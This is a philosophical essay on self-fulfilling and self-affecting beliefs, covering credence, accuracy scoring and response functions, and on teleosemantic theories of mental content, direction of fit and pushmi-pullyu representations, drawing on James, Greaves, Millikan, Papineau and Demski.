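# Must an agent's beliefs track the world when holding them can change it?

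## What is a belief that can change what it is about?

A belief is a state of mind that represents the world as being some way. Most beliefs do not affect what they are about. Snow has the same colour whatever anyone thinks, so a person who wants a good belief about its colour only has to find out what it is. Some beliefs, however, help determine how things turn out. For example, a student who expects to do badly in an exam may study harder and do well. Philosophers and economists have long studied such beliefs because the advice to fit beliefs to the facts gives less guidance when the facts depend on the beliefs.

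The American philosopher William James gives an example in a passage that appears under the title *Self-Verifying Beliefs*. A climber in the Alps has got himself stuck where the only way out is a dangerous leap. He has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can. If he feels hope and confidence, they steady his feet, and he may manage a jump he otherwise couldn't. If he feels fear and mistrust, he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, then jumps.

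The climber's belief that he will get across is true or false in the same way as any other belief. A forum post, *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?*, compares "snow is white" with "it will rain this evening" and "I will go to the beach this evening". Each is true exactly when the thing it describes is so. Nobody yet knows what will happen this evening, but a traveller from the tropics who has never seen snow doesn't know its colour either. The trip to the beach depends on the speaker's actions, but those are part of reality just as rain is, and the belief can turn out false because a tsunami closes the beach or the speaker doesn't feel like going. This seems right as an account of truth, but it doesn't help the climber much. The post treats the belief about the beach as a result of the decision to go, and its writer, answering a comment, makes no claims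 about cases where the world reacts to the belief itself, as it does in the climber's case.

### Credence and accuracy

Belief comes in degrees, and most of the theory in this area represents them as numbers. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so someone who is 70% sure that it will rain has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain. The content of a belief or credence is what it represents (here, that it will rain), and this content determines what would make the belief or credence correct.

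Accuracy is closeness to the truth. The ideal credence is 1 in a true proposition and 0 in a false one. The most popular measure of distance from this ideal is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between credence and truth value over all the propositions in question. With credence 0.7 in rain, the score is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) puts a minus sign in front, which makes higher scores better but leaves the ranking the same.

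The squaring ensures that the credence equal to the chance has the best expected score. Theorists call a score with this property strictly proper. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7, whatever anyone thinks. A credence of 0.7 then has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while credences of 0.5 and 0.9 both have a worse expected score of 0.25. This result depends on the chance staying fixed while the credence varies, as it does for ordinary beliefs.

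### How a belief and a fact can be connected

Ordinarily a fact causes the belief about it, as when someone sees that the snow is white, but the climber's belief is among the causes of the fact it is about. On the account Antill (2016) gives in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, a belief is self-fulfilling for a person in a context when holding it there is enough for its truth, and it is true in virtue of her holding it. Antill shows that the conditional "if she believed it, it would be true" is too weak to serve as the definition. A careful observer who always checks the window satisfies that conditional about rain, because she would not believe it was raining unless it were, yet the rain does not depend on her belief.

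This definition is relative to a person and an occasion. A tennis player's confidence during a match may win it for her, while the same confidence hours earlier, or in someone else, has no effect on the result. "In virtue of" is also broader than causation. For example, the belief that one is thinking does not cause the thinking, because believing is itself a form of thinking.

Antill reserves the word for beliefs that suffice for their own truth. Most real examples are weaker. Tal and Silva, in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, mention optimism that improves a patient's odds of surviving cancer, and confidence that a candidate will win, which keeps a few supporters at home and slightly lowers the candidate's odds. All of these are self-affecting beliefs, a broader term for beliefs that, when held, change the chance that they or other beliefs of the same agent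 are true.

A belief and a fact can also be correlated although neither causes the other. Reaber, in *Rational Feedback*, describes an utterly reliable predictor who has forecast someone's credence and already set the chance of the event accordingly. The event may even be in the past by the time the person forms the credence, so the credence cannot influence it. Both the credence and the chance depend on whatever facts about the person the predictor used. Reaber calls this Newcombian feedback, after Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box or leaves it empty according to a forecast of the player's choice. He thinks a rational person should treat it much like causal feedback, but he does not develop the question.

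Finally, a belief can change something other than its own subject. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein discuss such a case, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves published in 2013. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and the more confident she is that the first child is there, the less likely each of them is to come out. Her credence about the first child has no effect on that child, but it does affect how accurate she can be about the other ten.

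### The response function

When an agent's credence in an event can affect the event's chance, the response function f gives that chance, f(x), for each credence x the agent might hold. Reaber introduces the idea with a mind reader who measures a person's credence x in a proposition and then ensures that the proposition has chance f(x) at some later time. The mind reader serves only to make the dependence exact. Nerves, a boss or an electorate could also make the chance depend on the credence, though less precisely.

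On a graph with credence on the horizontal axis and chance on the vertical axis, each running from 0 to 1, chance equals credence along the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right.

An ordinary belief has a flat response function. If the chance of rain is 0.3 whatever anyone thinks, the graph of chance against confidence is a horizontal line at 0.3. The function rises for a belief that tends to fulfil itself, since more confidence brings a higher chance, and falls for one that tends to defeat itself. Reaber traces part of the subject to a question that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked in 1954, whether anyone can publicly predict an outcome that the prediction will influence. In an election, for example, a high forecast for a candidate raises her share of the vote if voters like to join the winning side, and lowers it if they rally to the underdog. Response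 functions can also change direction. Tal and Silva suggest a case in which middling confidence makes an event more likely and very low confidence rules it out.

A fixed point is a credence that equals the chance the event has once the agent holds that credence, that is, a value of x for which f(x) = x. On the graph, fixed points are where the response function meets the diagonal. The flat line at 0.3 meets it only at 0.3, so when belief has no influence, finding the fixed point is the same as following the usual rule of matching one's credence to the chance.

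When confidence helps, so that f is a rising line, there can also be just one credence that equals the chance it produces. Suppose a patient's chance of recovery rises evenly from 0.3 with no confidence to 0.7 with complete confidence, so that f(x) = 0.3 + 0.4x. At credence 0.9 her chance is 0.66. If she lowers her credence to 0.66, the chance drops to about 0.56, and further corrections bring her towards 0.5, the only credence that equals the resulting chance.

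Other curves meet the diagonal at several separate points. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes a startup founder who asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her company is to succeed. Investors will read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, the chance of success becomes 0.1, and if it announces 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9. A forecast of 0.8 would also come true, but that point is unstable. This is a performative prediction, because an announced forecast moves the outcome rather than a private belief, but the mathematics is the same in both cases.

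Why should an agent care about fixed points? Reaber argues that a rational credence has to be one. Someone whose credence is not a fixed point, and who knows both her credence and the response function, has one degree of confidence in an event while knowing that its chance is something else. He also gives a more formal version, using the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that a person who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to it. Let P be the agent's credence function, A the event, and c her credence in A. Then:

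P(A) = P(A | P(A) = c)

= P(A | the chance of A is f(c), and P(A) = c)

= f(c)

The first line holds because she is certain of her own credence, so conditioning on it changes nothing. The next holds because she is certain of the response function, and the last follows from the Principal Principle. Since P(A) is c, it follows that c = f(c).

The argument makes the strong assumption that the agent knows both the response function and her own credence exactly, and knows that her credence at this moment is the one that counts. A climber who doesn't know that nerves affect jumping can hold a credence away from a fixed point without any conflict among his beliefs. He is wrong about his chances, but he can't tell that from what he knows.

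### Promotion and Leap

Greaves also devised two simpler cases, and between them they contain most of the trouble.

In the Promotion case, Alice hopes for a better job, and her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence. She can't hide how confident she is, so if her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. At a credence of 0.9, her chance is 0.1. If she notices this and lowers her credence to 0.1, her chance rises to 0.9, and she is as far off as before, in the other direction. The response function, which plots her chance against her credence, is a straight line falling from the upper left corner to the lower right. It crosses the diagonal, where credence equals chance, only once. Solving x = 1 − x puts this single fixed point at 1/2.

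In Leap, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, much like James's climber, and confidence helps him. His chance of getting across equals his credence that he will. The response function now lies along the diagonal, so every credence is a fixed point. A credence of 0.2 gives him a 20% chance and a credence of 0.95 gives him a 95% chance, so he would be right in either case. Learning more about the chasm or his own legs would not favour one credence over another, because the rule already accounts for them.

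Promotion and Leap are simpler than real cases, and each has at least one fixed point. Some response functions have none, in which case no credence matches the chance it brings about.

### Three questions that come apart

Leap separates three questions about a belief: what it represents, whether it is accurate once the agent holds it, and whether the agent can use accuracy to decide which belief to adopt. For a belief about snow, the answers are so closely linked that few people would think to separate the questions.

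The response function gives Bob's chance of crossing for each degree of some inner state, and the arithmetic is the same whether that state is an opinion that he will get across or a resolve to do so. If he falls, an opinion was mistaken, but if the state was a resolve, the failure lies in the jump. Some philosophers suspect that a state which produces the fact it is about cannot be a belief at all. Antill answers by distinguishing the belief, the proposition believed, and the state of affairs that makes the proposition true. Which of these brings another into existence is a separate question from which sets the standard of correctness. Bob's confidence may help cause the crossing, but whether he crosses still determines whether he was right. This distinction leaves room for self-fulfilling beliefs, though it does not show that any particular state, including Bob's, is one.

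If the state is a belief, its accuracy once a person holds it depends only on how it compares with the world, however the world came to be that way. Konek and Levinstein illustrate this with God's belief that there is light. Even if the belief causes the light, it has no value as a belief until the light is there. It then has value because it is true, with no extra credit for having made itself true. They therefore distinguish how well a state fits the world from how much accuracy a person produces by coming to be in that state.

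Neither measure gives Bob a unique best credence. Every credence does equally well on fit. If his credence is 0.2, he knows that his chance is 0.2, and because the Brier score is strictly proper, he expects any other credence to score worse given that chance. The credences do differ in the accuracy they would produce. Bob's expected score at credence x is x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x², which simplifies to x(1 − x). That is 0.25 at credence 1/2, 0.09 at 0.9, and 0, a perfect score, at both ends. Bob would therefore score perfectly whether he was certain that he would get across or certain that he would fall, because his certainty would make either belief true.

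## How does an inner state come to represent something in the world?

Scoring Bob's credence at the edge of the chasm only makes sense if the credence is about whether he will get across. But the credence is presumably also an arrangement of neurons in his head, and most physical arrangements aren't about anything. A theory of content has to explain what makes this one about the leap. It also has to allow for mistakes, since a state that couldn't be wrong about the leap would hardly be a belief about it.

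Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, thinks it is reasonable to start explaining what a sentence means by how people understand it. "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" means what it does because English speakers understand it that way. But to understand the sentence is to have a thought, and the thought's meaning must be explained too. If it comes from a further thought that interprets the first, the explanation never ends. Many philosophers end this regress by appealing to consciousness. Others, including Papineau, want to explain meaning by something that doesn't already involve a mind, and an obvious place to begin is reliable correspondence between a state and a condition in the world.

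### Correspondence as information

Smoke is a sign of fire, and the number of rings in a trunk is a sign of the tree's age, whether or not anyone looks. Mann and Pain (2021) use both as examples of natural correlation in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of content on such connections in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Dretske says that an event of type R indicates a condition C when C holds and the probability of C given R is one, provided certain background conditions are met.

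Few everyday signs are perfectly reliable. Some fires produce no smoke, and smoke can have other causes. Mutual information, a measure from information theory, allows for degrees of reliability. It is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is usually measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.

Take a sensor that turns on a car's headlights in the dark. Suppose that it is dark half the time, and that the sensor gives the right reading 95% of the time in the dark and 95% of the time in the light. Before anyone checks the reading, the uncertainty about the light is 1 bit. Afterwards one condition has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05, which leaves an uncertainty of

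−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

With an error rate of 5%, the reading carries about 0.71 bits of information about the light. A perfect sensor would carry 1 bit, and one that was right half the time would carry none. These errors remove about 29% of the information, far more than 5%, because wrong readings look the same as correct ones.

### What correlation leaves out

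The example stipulated which readings were wrong. Correlation alone can't determine that, as the American philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out. On the crudest causal theory, a state represents that a cat is present if and only if the presence of a cat always causes it. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan sees a small fox and forms the belief that cats usually cause in her. She is mistaken, but under the theory, a state that foxes sometimes cause can't represent cats. It must mean something like "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. Any apparent error widens the content in this way, so it no longer counts as an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

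Papineau raises the same problem for desires in his earlier chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993). A desire has many side effects that nobody wanted, so it can't be a desire for whatever it brings about.

Allowing for degrees of correlation doesn't help much. Suppose mud on the headlight sensor causes all its false readings of "dark". Its "dark" readings then correlate better with "dark or muddy" than with darkness. Mutual information doesn't even determine which reading stands for which condition. If a mechanic crosses the wires so that the sensor reads "light" in the dark 95% of the time and "dark" in the light just as often, the mutual information is still 0.71 bits.

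*Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* describes Usher's requirement that a state carry more mutual information about what it represents than about anything else. This allows for Joan's error if her state correlates more closely with cats than with foxes. But suppose cats affect her state only through the light that enters her eyes. Then her state can't carry more information about cats than about that light, and it will usually carry less. Unless something else rules out the light as what her state represents, her belief is about light.

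Mutual information also has no direction. For variables X and Y it is the sum, over every pair of values x and y, of

p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

and swapping X and Y changes nothing. The darkness outside carries 0.71 bits about the headlight sensor, exactly as much as the sensor carries about the darkness, but nobody thinks that nightfall represents the state of a sensor. Causation does have a direction, so one might say that effects represent their causes. That gives the wrong answer for thoughts about tomorrow, which tomorrow can't have caused. It does worse with self-affecting beliefs. Bob's confidence is among the causes of his crossing, and his crossing isn't about his confidence.

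### Functions, producers and consumers

Dretske later proposed that a state represents a condition if it has the function of indicating that condition. This allows for error, because a thing can fail to perform its function. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on the most common account of functions in this area, a trait's function is whatever its earlier instances did that led natural selection to favour it. Learning can also give things functions, by keeping what has worked. Theories that explain content through such functions are known as teleosemantics.

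Dretske saw a difficulty with his own proposal. Certain ocean bacteria need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that respond to magnetic north and steer them down to the oxygen-poor sediment on the sea floor. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. This seems to be a case of misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate sediment. But natural selection favoured the magnets for finding sediment by means of the magnetic field, so it seems just as good to say that their function is to indicate the local field, which they did correctly.

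The American philosopher Ruth Millikan pays more attention to what happens after a sign is triggered. In her theory, a producer makes each representation and a consumer responds to it, and natural selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. For example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn others, and nearby beavers dive. To find out what the slap means, we look at when diving helped earlier beavers survive and ask what match between slaps and the world explains the benefit. Diving helped when there was danger at the place and time of the slap, so a slap means that there is danger there and then. If there is no danger, the slap is false, and the beavers that dive waste some energy.

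The same rule pairs each possible slap with a condition specific to its place and time. Honeybee dances follow a richer rule, in which the length and direction of the dancer's run correspond to the distance and direction of the nectar. A dance of a length that no bee had ever performed would still have a content, because the rule would pair that length with a distance.

Mann and Pain stress that such a rule is more than a natural correlation with a function added. Someone can misread a tree's rings, but the rings themselves can't be false, as a bee's dance can, because nothing shaped them for use as a sign. The dance can also be right by accident, if the dancer makes a mistake but there happens to be nectar where the dance points. Some philosophers, including Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, accept that signals can succeed or fail in guiding behaviour but deny that this amounts to truth or falsity.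 Mann and Pain reply that most of these critics never say what more truth would require. Hutto and Myin do say that a true or false state must represent its object under some particular description, but Mann and Pain answer that a theory of content doesn't need this condition.

In Papineau's version, suppose a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and B serves the consumer's purpose E only in certain conditions. Then R represents the condition C that ensures B brings about E. In his 2016 chapter he applies this to vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Looking up is the right response when an eagle is nearby, so the second call means "eagle".

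A monkey's eagle call would mean "eagle" even if most eagle calls were false alarms. Suppose that clouds and aeroplanes set off nine calls in ten. The call would then correlate poorly with eagles. But looking up needlessly does a monkey very little harm, and missing an eagle may kill it, so natural selection could favour a call that is usually false. The benefit comes entirely from the one call in ten when there is an eagle, and on Papineau's account a function is always a benefit of this sort.

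For creatures with beliefs and desires, Papineau first explains what desires represent, then uses that to explain beliefs. A desire is for the effect that led selection or learning to favour it. A belief is true under the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. For example, if a belief leads someone who wants food to go to the fridge, it is the belief that there is food in the fridge, because that is the condition under which going there gets him food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes two complications. The first is that an action usually rests on many beliefs at once, which Papineau handles by comparing sets of beliefs that overlap. The second is that even if all those beliefs are true, success may depend on background conditions, such as gravity, about which the person has no beliefs, and how to handle these is still open.

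Some beliefs seem to serve their purpose whether or not they are true. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau considers the belief, before an unavoidable fight, that one won't get hurt. Natural selection may have disposed people to believe this because those who do are less likely to flinch. If so, the belief serves its purpose even in people who are about to get hurt, and the teleological theory seems to imply that it is true of them. Papineau replies that preventing flinching is a special purpose, and that only a belief's normal purpose, helping to satisfy desires, fixes its content. He imagines a coward who wants above all to avoid a scratch. If he goes into battle because of the belief and gets hurt, his desire isn't satisfied, so the belief has failed at its normal purpose.

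James's climber fits this distinction fairly well. His confidence counts as confidence that he can make the jump because, if he can, jumping gets him what he wants. The confidence also steadies his feet, but that isn't why it has this content. A belief's useful effect can therefore differ from its content, even when the effect helps make the belief true.

### Flies, food or small dark things

The frog is a standard test case in teleosemantics. It shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, and mostly catches flies. Its visual system is the producer of an inner signal, and the mechanism that fires the tongue is the consumer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long disagreement over what the signal represents.

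Millikan holds that the signal that makes a frog snap represents frog food, because the tongue mechanism's job is to feed the frog, and it fed earlier frogs when the signal coincided with food. Karen Neander instead starts with the visual system. Natural selection favoured it for responding to things that are small, dark and moving. It couldn't have favoured sensitivity to nutritional value, because no frog's eyes have ever detected that. So if a frog snaps at a rolling bit of gravel, the signal is false on Millikan's account but true on Neander's. Neander still allows for errors, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, attacks an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

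Fodor objected that a history of selection can't determine whether a frog's inner state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Suppose that, where frogs live, all flies, and only flies, are small, dark, moving things. Then a frog that snaps at one also snaps at the other, and benefits equally under either description. Millikan and Neander each have a principled way to choose, but they choose differently, and each choice has a drawback.

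On Millikan's account, the frog's signal represents food, which explains why snapping feeds the frog. The account also risks including too much in what the signal represents, since the food helped earlier frogs only if it carried no infection and no crow was nearby. Millikan answers that the frog's visual system receives no information about infections or crows. This reply seems sensible, but it relies on what the frog can detect, which is the starting point of Neander's account.

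Paul Pietroski devised a story to show that Millikan's theory can assign strange contents to inner states. A mutation lets some colour-blind creatures, the kimu, detect red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators, the snorf, that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that red triggers in the kimu means that there are no snorf here. Pietroski thinks it plainly means red, since the kimu would happily run to a red flag in a crowd of snorf. On Neander's theory, too, it means red. Millikan accepts the odd result and argues that a state need not represent what triggers it.

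Neander's contents fit better with the science of vision, in which the visual system represents surface features before anything deeper. But her theory covers only perception, and most human beliefs are about things with no characteristic look. Bergman takes a third view, that the frog's signal has no fully definite content, much as a vague word has no sharp boundary, and that the same needn't be true of human beliefs. This seems reasonable, because the frog has no separate desires and beliefs that could combine in different ways, and in people those combinations do much to distinguish one content from another.

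### A duplicate with no history

All of these theories make content depend on the past. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that poses a problem for them. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. The duplicate, called Swampman, has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so these theories imply that nothing in him has a function and that he has no beliefs. Yet he would talk like the original, and would apparently notice that the swamp was wet and head for the bank.

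*Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (Papineau 2022) gives the objection a basis beyond intuition. Content is worth ascribing because it shows when behaviour will succeed. A frog's tongue catches an insect when the insect is where the signal places it. That pattern holds in the present, and Swampman's behaviour would show it too, so history seems to add nothing. Some philosophers have dropped history from their accounts for this reason. Bence Nanay, for example, holds roughly that a trait's function is whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, though critics have heavily attacked this account.

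Papineau keeps the appeal to history and compares teleosemantics with the discovery that water is H₂O. We can imagine a liquid that looks and flows like water but has a different composition. It wouldn't be water, and imagining it doesn't refute chemistry. In the same way, Swampman might pass every everyday test for having beliefs and still lack what real believers have in common. In an earlier paper, *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau calls Swampman "not even the start of an objection".

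Peter Schulte finds the comparison with water weak. Being made of H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, but a history of selection doesn't explain what a person's brain states do now, since Swampman's states do the same things without it. Papineau replies that the underlying nature of a kind can be historical, and that a shared history of selection unites the systems that represent. He also grants that one can usefully analyse representation through functions without any commitment about history. This concession narrows the dispute considerably. Both sides tie a state's content to the conditions under which acting on it succeeds, but they disagree about whether the past has to determine what counts as success.

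### Why the map is about the territory

Abram Demski, who writes on the theory of agents, proposes more generally in the forum post *Teleosemantics!* that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. The process may be natural selection, a brain revising its beliefs, or a person choosing words.

Demski came to this view through a puzzle about comparing beliefs to a map and the world to a territory. A paper map has a meaning because people read it, and they need beliefs to do so. If those beliefs are themselves maps, they seem to need a reader inside the head. Demski objects to the reply that the map simply corresponds to the territory, whoever reads it, because a search for the best fit will turn up many accidental matches that have nothing to do with meaning. Demski adds that best fit is also a poor guide to what false beliefs are about. A blindfolded person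 in Paris who thinks she is in London may have a detailed picture that is wrong in every detail but is still about her actual surroundings.

Optimisation also gives the relation a direction, which mutual information lacks. A map and the coast it shows carry the same amount of information about each other. On Demski's account, the map is about the coast because the cartographer redrew the map to match the coast and left the coast alone.

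This invites a further regress. If a symbol's meaning depends on what an optimiser was trying to match, it may depend on the optimiser's thoughts, whose meaning would also need explaining. Papineau's theory stops the regress early, because a consumer interprets a signal by acting on it. The vervet that looks up needs no further thought about what the call means. Demski's later post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces a chain of optimisers for a language model. A training algorithm optimised the model, people optimised the algorithm, and evolution optimised the people. Evolution has no mind, so the chain can end there without leaving more thoughts to explain.

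Demski doesn't insist that the chain end in evolution. He distinguishes being optimised by an actual past process from having the structure one would expect optimisation to produce. If structure is enough, Swampman's thoughts have meaning at once and the regress never starts, but "1+1=2" also has meaning when drifting gas particles happen to spell it out. If history is required, the gas pattern means nothing, and neither do Swampman's very first thoughts, though his brain would soon begin to correct them against what he saw. Demski treats this as a choice between two usable notions and says his discussion is too loose for firm conclusions.

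His account of direction has a gap that matters more for beliefs that can change what they describe. He admits in the first post that one can improve the fit between a map and a territory by changing either. He allows that the full answer may be complicated, but his main reply is that when we describe something, we select the map to fit the territory. When he tells someone something, he picks claims that are true rather than using all his powers to make his claims true.

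This is easy to apply to the cartographer, since redrawing the map doesn't move the coast. But in Leap, Bob can't change his credence without also changing his chance of getting across. Every credence fits equally well, so selection for fit alone wouldn't favour any of them.

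## What does a state represent when its job is to change the world?

When a representation doesn't match the world, sometimes the mistake is in what someone did rather than in the representation. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this in 1957 with two lists. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he seems to buy. Suppose both lists say "butter", but the basket contains margarine. The detective should change "butter" to "margarine" on her list, because her mistake is in the record. It would be absurd for the man to correct his mistake that way, since he made it when he picked up the margarine.

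Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are descriptive states, like the detective's record, because their job is to match how things are. Desires and intentions are directive states, like the shopping list, because their job is to bring something about. Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) retells the story with a single grocery list that can serve as instructions before the trip and as an inventory afterwards. The marks on the paper are the same in both uses, so something other than the marks must determine the direction of fit.

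### Three readings of direction of fit

Konek and Levinstein compare three accounts of the direction-of-fit metaphor. Michael Smith's account is about how states tend to behave. A belief that it is raining tends to disappear when the believer sees that it isn't, while a desire for rain tends to persist and disposes the person to bring rain about if she can. Lloyd Humberstone's account appeals to intentions about one's own attitudes. Someone who believes something intends not to believe it if it is false, while someone who desires something intends that it be true, given that she desires it.

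Both accounts describe something real, but they have trouble as definitions. A stubborn man may go on believing that he locked the door after seeing it open, and his state still seems to be a belief, though a bad one. Smith's account also relies on perception, which already has the direction of fit of a belief. Humberstone's relies on intentions, which are already directive, and a frog presumably has no intentions about its own attitudes. Self-fulfilling beliefs are a further problem for Smith, because if a belief always makes itself true, its owner never perceives anything to the contrary, and nobody can observe whether such a perception would end the belief.

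Konek and Levinstein prefer Anscombe's reading, which is about what counts as a mistake. A belief is better the more accurate it is. When a desire and the world disagree, the action is at fault, and an action is good to the extent that it causes the world to satisfy the desire. The stubborn man is an easy case on this reading, since his belief is bad by the standard for beliefs. But we can apply these standards only once we know whether a state is a belief or a desire, and Konek and Levinstein decline to use them as a theory of what beliefs and desires are.

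### Setting the state by hand

We can't tell from correlation which kind of state we have. Suppose the headlight sensor described earlier, which gives the right reading 95% of the time, is in a place where it is dark half the time. Compare it with a controller in a photographer's darkroom that spends half its time in a "dark" state, which closes a shutter, and half in a "light" state, which opens it. The shutter ends up in the wrong position 5% of the time.

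In both places, the state and the light agree 95% of the time, and each carries 0.71 bits of information about the other. Someone who only kept records couldn't tell the two places apart, but someone who set the state with a coin toss or changed the light would see the difference.

| | Headlight sensor | Darkroom controller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of darkness when an observer finds the state at "dark" | 95% | 95% |
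| Chance of darkness after someone sets the state to "dark" | 50% | 95% |
| Chance that the state is "dark" after someone darkens the surroundings | 95% | 50% |

Setting the sensor to "dark" doesn't make night fall, so its response function is flat. The controller's response function rises, because setting its state changes the room. This intervention test shows the direction of influence, which mutual information does not.

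This test isn't enough to determine content, however. The sensor also turns on the headlights, so it passes the test for a controller if we ask about the headlights instead of the sky. The darkroom controller warms its motor, makes a click and wears down a hinge. Setting its state by hand changes all of these, but presumably it doesn't represent any of them.

A state can also be directive without passing the test. Millikan points out that most desires may never be satisfied. Some people want to square the circle, which is impossible, and many want it to rain tomorrow, which they can't bring about. Giving someone a desire for rain wouldn't change the weather, but the state would still be a desire for rain.

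Bob's credence at the edge of the chasm poses the opposite problem. Changing it directly changes his chance of getting across, but it may still be an opinion. The test shows what a state causes, but to find the state's content, we also need to know which of those effects, if any, it is the state's job to produce.

### States that describe and direct

Millikan answers this with the same notion of function that she uses for beaver slaps and bee dances. A representation is directive when it has the function of guiding whatever uses it to produce the condition that would satisfy it. A blueprint, for example, guides builders to produce the house it shows. A representation is descriptive when its user can succeed in the normal way only if a certain condition holds. Someone's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help her stay dry or work out whether Susan returned the umbrella,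 but in both cases only if the umbrella is there.

*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that the producer of a descriptive sign has the job of making the sign match the world, while the consumer of a directive sign has the job of making the world match the sign.

Millikan argues that even a new desire can have a function. Natural selection can't have favoured the desire to climb Mount Everest backwards, because probably nobody had it before. She compares such desires to a chameleon's colours. A chameleon may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, and the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has that function. In the same way, a new desire gets its function from the mechanisms that make and use desires.

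Some representations are both descriptive and directive. When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks. The call's function is to get them to come and eat, and it does them good only if there is food. Millikan concludes that the call means both "here's food now" and "come here now and eat". She calls such signs pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. The headlight sensor is a rough mechanical counterpart, since its "dark" state both responds to darkness and turns on the lights.

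Millikan thinks the hen's call is more primitive than a belief or a desire, rather than a combination of the two. To act on a pure description, a creature also needs a goal, and to act on a pure goal it also needs facts, so it must be able to combine them by inference. The chicks don't need any of this, because the call directly makes them run to wherever the hen finds food. Beliefs and desires would then have evolved later, once animals could store information with no immediate use and have goals they didn't yet know how to reach. Millikan suspects that human intentions are also pushmi-pullyu states, in which the description and the directive coincide.

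Millikan finds examples in language too. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" describes a custom and enforces it at the same time. "The meeting is adjourned", said by the chair, is more puzzling because it seems to make itself true. Millikan separates two things that the sentence describes: the chair is adjourning the meeting, and the proceedings will now stop. The first is true once the right person has said the words at the right time, even if the members go on to debate three more motions. The second is false if they carry on, although the sentence also directs them to stop.

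A sentence that can create the fact it describes can still be false if the speaker lacks the authority to do so. If a man with no authority puts up a sign that reads "This road is legally closed", the road remains legally open, so the sign is false.

### Does every representation do both?

In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that Millikan's theory makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu, a representation that both describes and directs. On the theory, every representation has a consumer that is supposed to produce some effect, and the representation describes the condition that explains the consumer's past success. The representation is also supposed to get the consumer to produce the effect, and on the pushmi-pullyu account this is enough for it to direct the consumer to do so.

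If this is right, the theory rules out the pure beliefs and desires that Millikan thinks people have. It also loses what Artiga takes to be the main reason for believing in pushmi-pullyu states, namely that they would help explain where purely directive states came from.

One way out is to say that a state is directive only when it is tied to particular behaviour. Papineau, for instance, thinks a state no longer devoted to any specific routine becomes purely informational. Artiga replies with a variation on the beavers. Suppose that when beavers hear a slap, some hide, some flee, some attack the intruder, some guard the burrow and some stop to think. The slap still means danger, because danger is the condition that made all these responses useful. But we can identify that condition only by starting with a definite set of responses that the slap is supposed to produce. Artiga thinks this set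 gives the slap a directive content, although he allows that this content may be much less definite than that of a simpler signal.

Another response is to limit double content to basic representations, such as those of frogs and bacteria. Artiga asks what objective feature would make their content different in kind. Teleosemanticists usually place simple and complex representations on a continuum, and Millikan herself counts some sophisticated human sentences as pushmi-pullyus.

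Millikan has replied that the argument misunderstands her position and leaves out central parts of her theory that are incompatible with its conclusion. The argument's most doubtful step seems to be the move from a belief having effects to the belief directing them. The belief about the umbrella is supposed to help its owner stay dry, lend the umbrella to a friend or draw a conclusion about Susan, depending on what she wants. If the belief directs her to do whichever of these she currently wants, it gives her very little direction.

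The case for pushmi-pullyu states also needn't depend on Millikan's theory of content. Very simple organisms adjust their behaviour to their surroundings without drawing inferences, and a state that both describes and directs would explain how they do it. If teleosemantics can't accommodate such states, that may be a defect in teleosemantics. This defence covers fewer cases than Millikan wanted, though. If an animal could take "there is food over there" from a call and use it as a premise for some other purpose, it would have a description separate from the direction, and there would be less reason to treat the two as a single primitive state. People separate facts from goals all the time, so human thought may contain few pushmi-pullyu states or none.

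### Signals in a simple game

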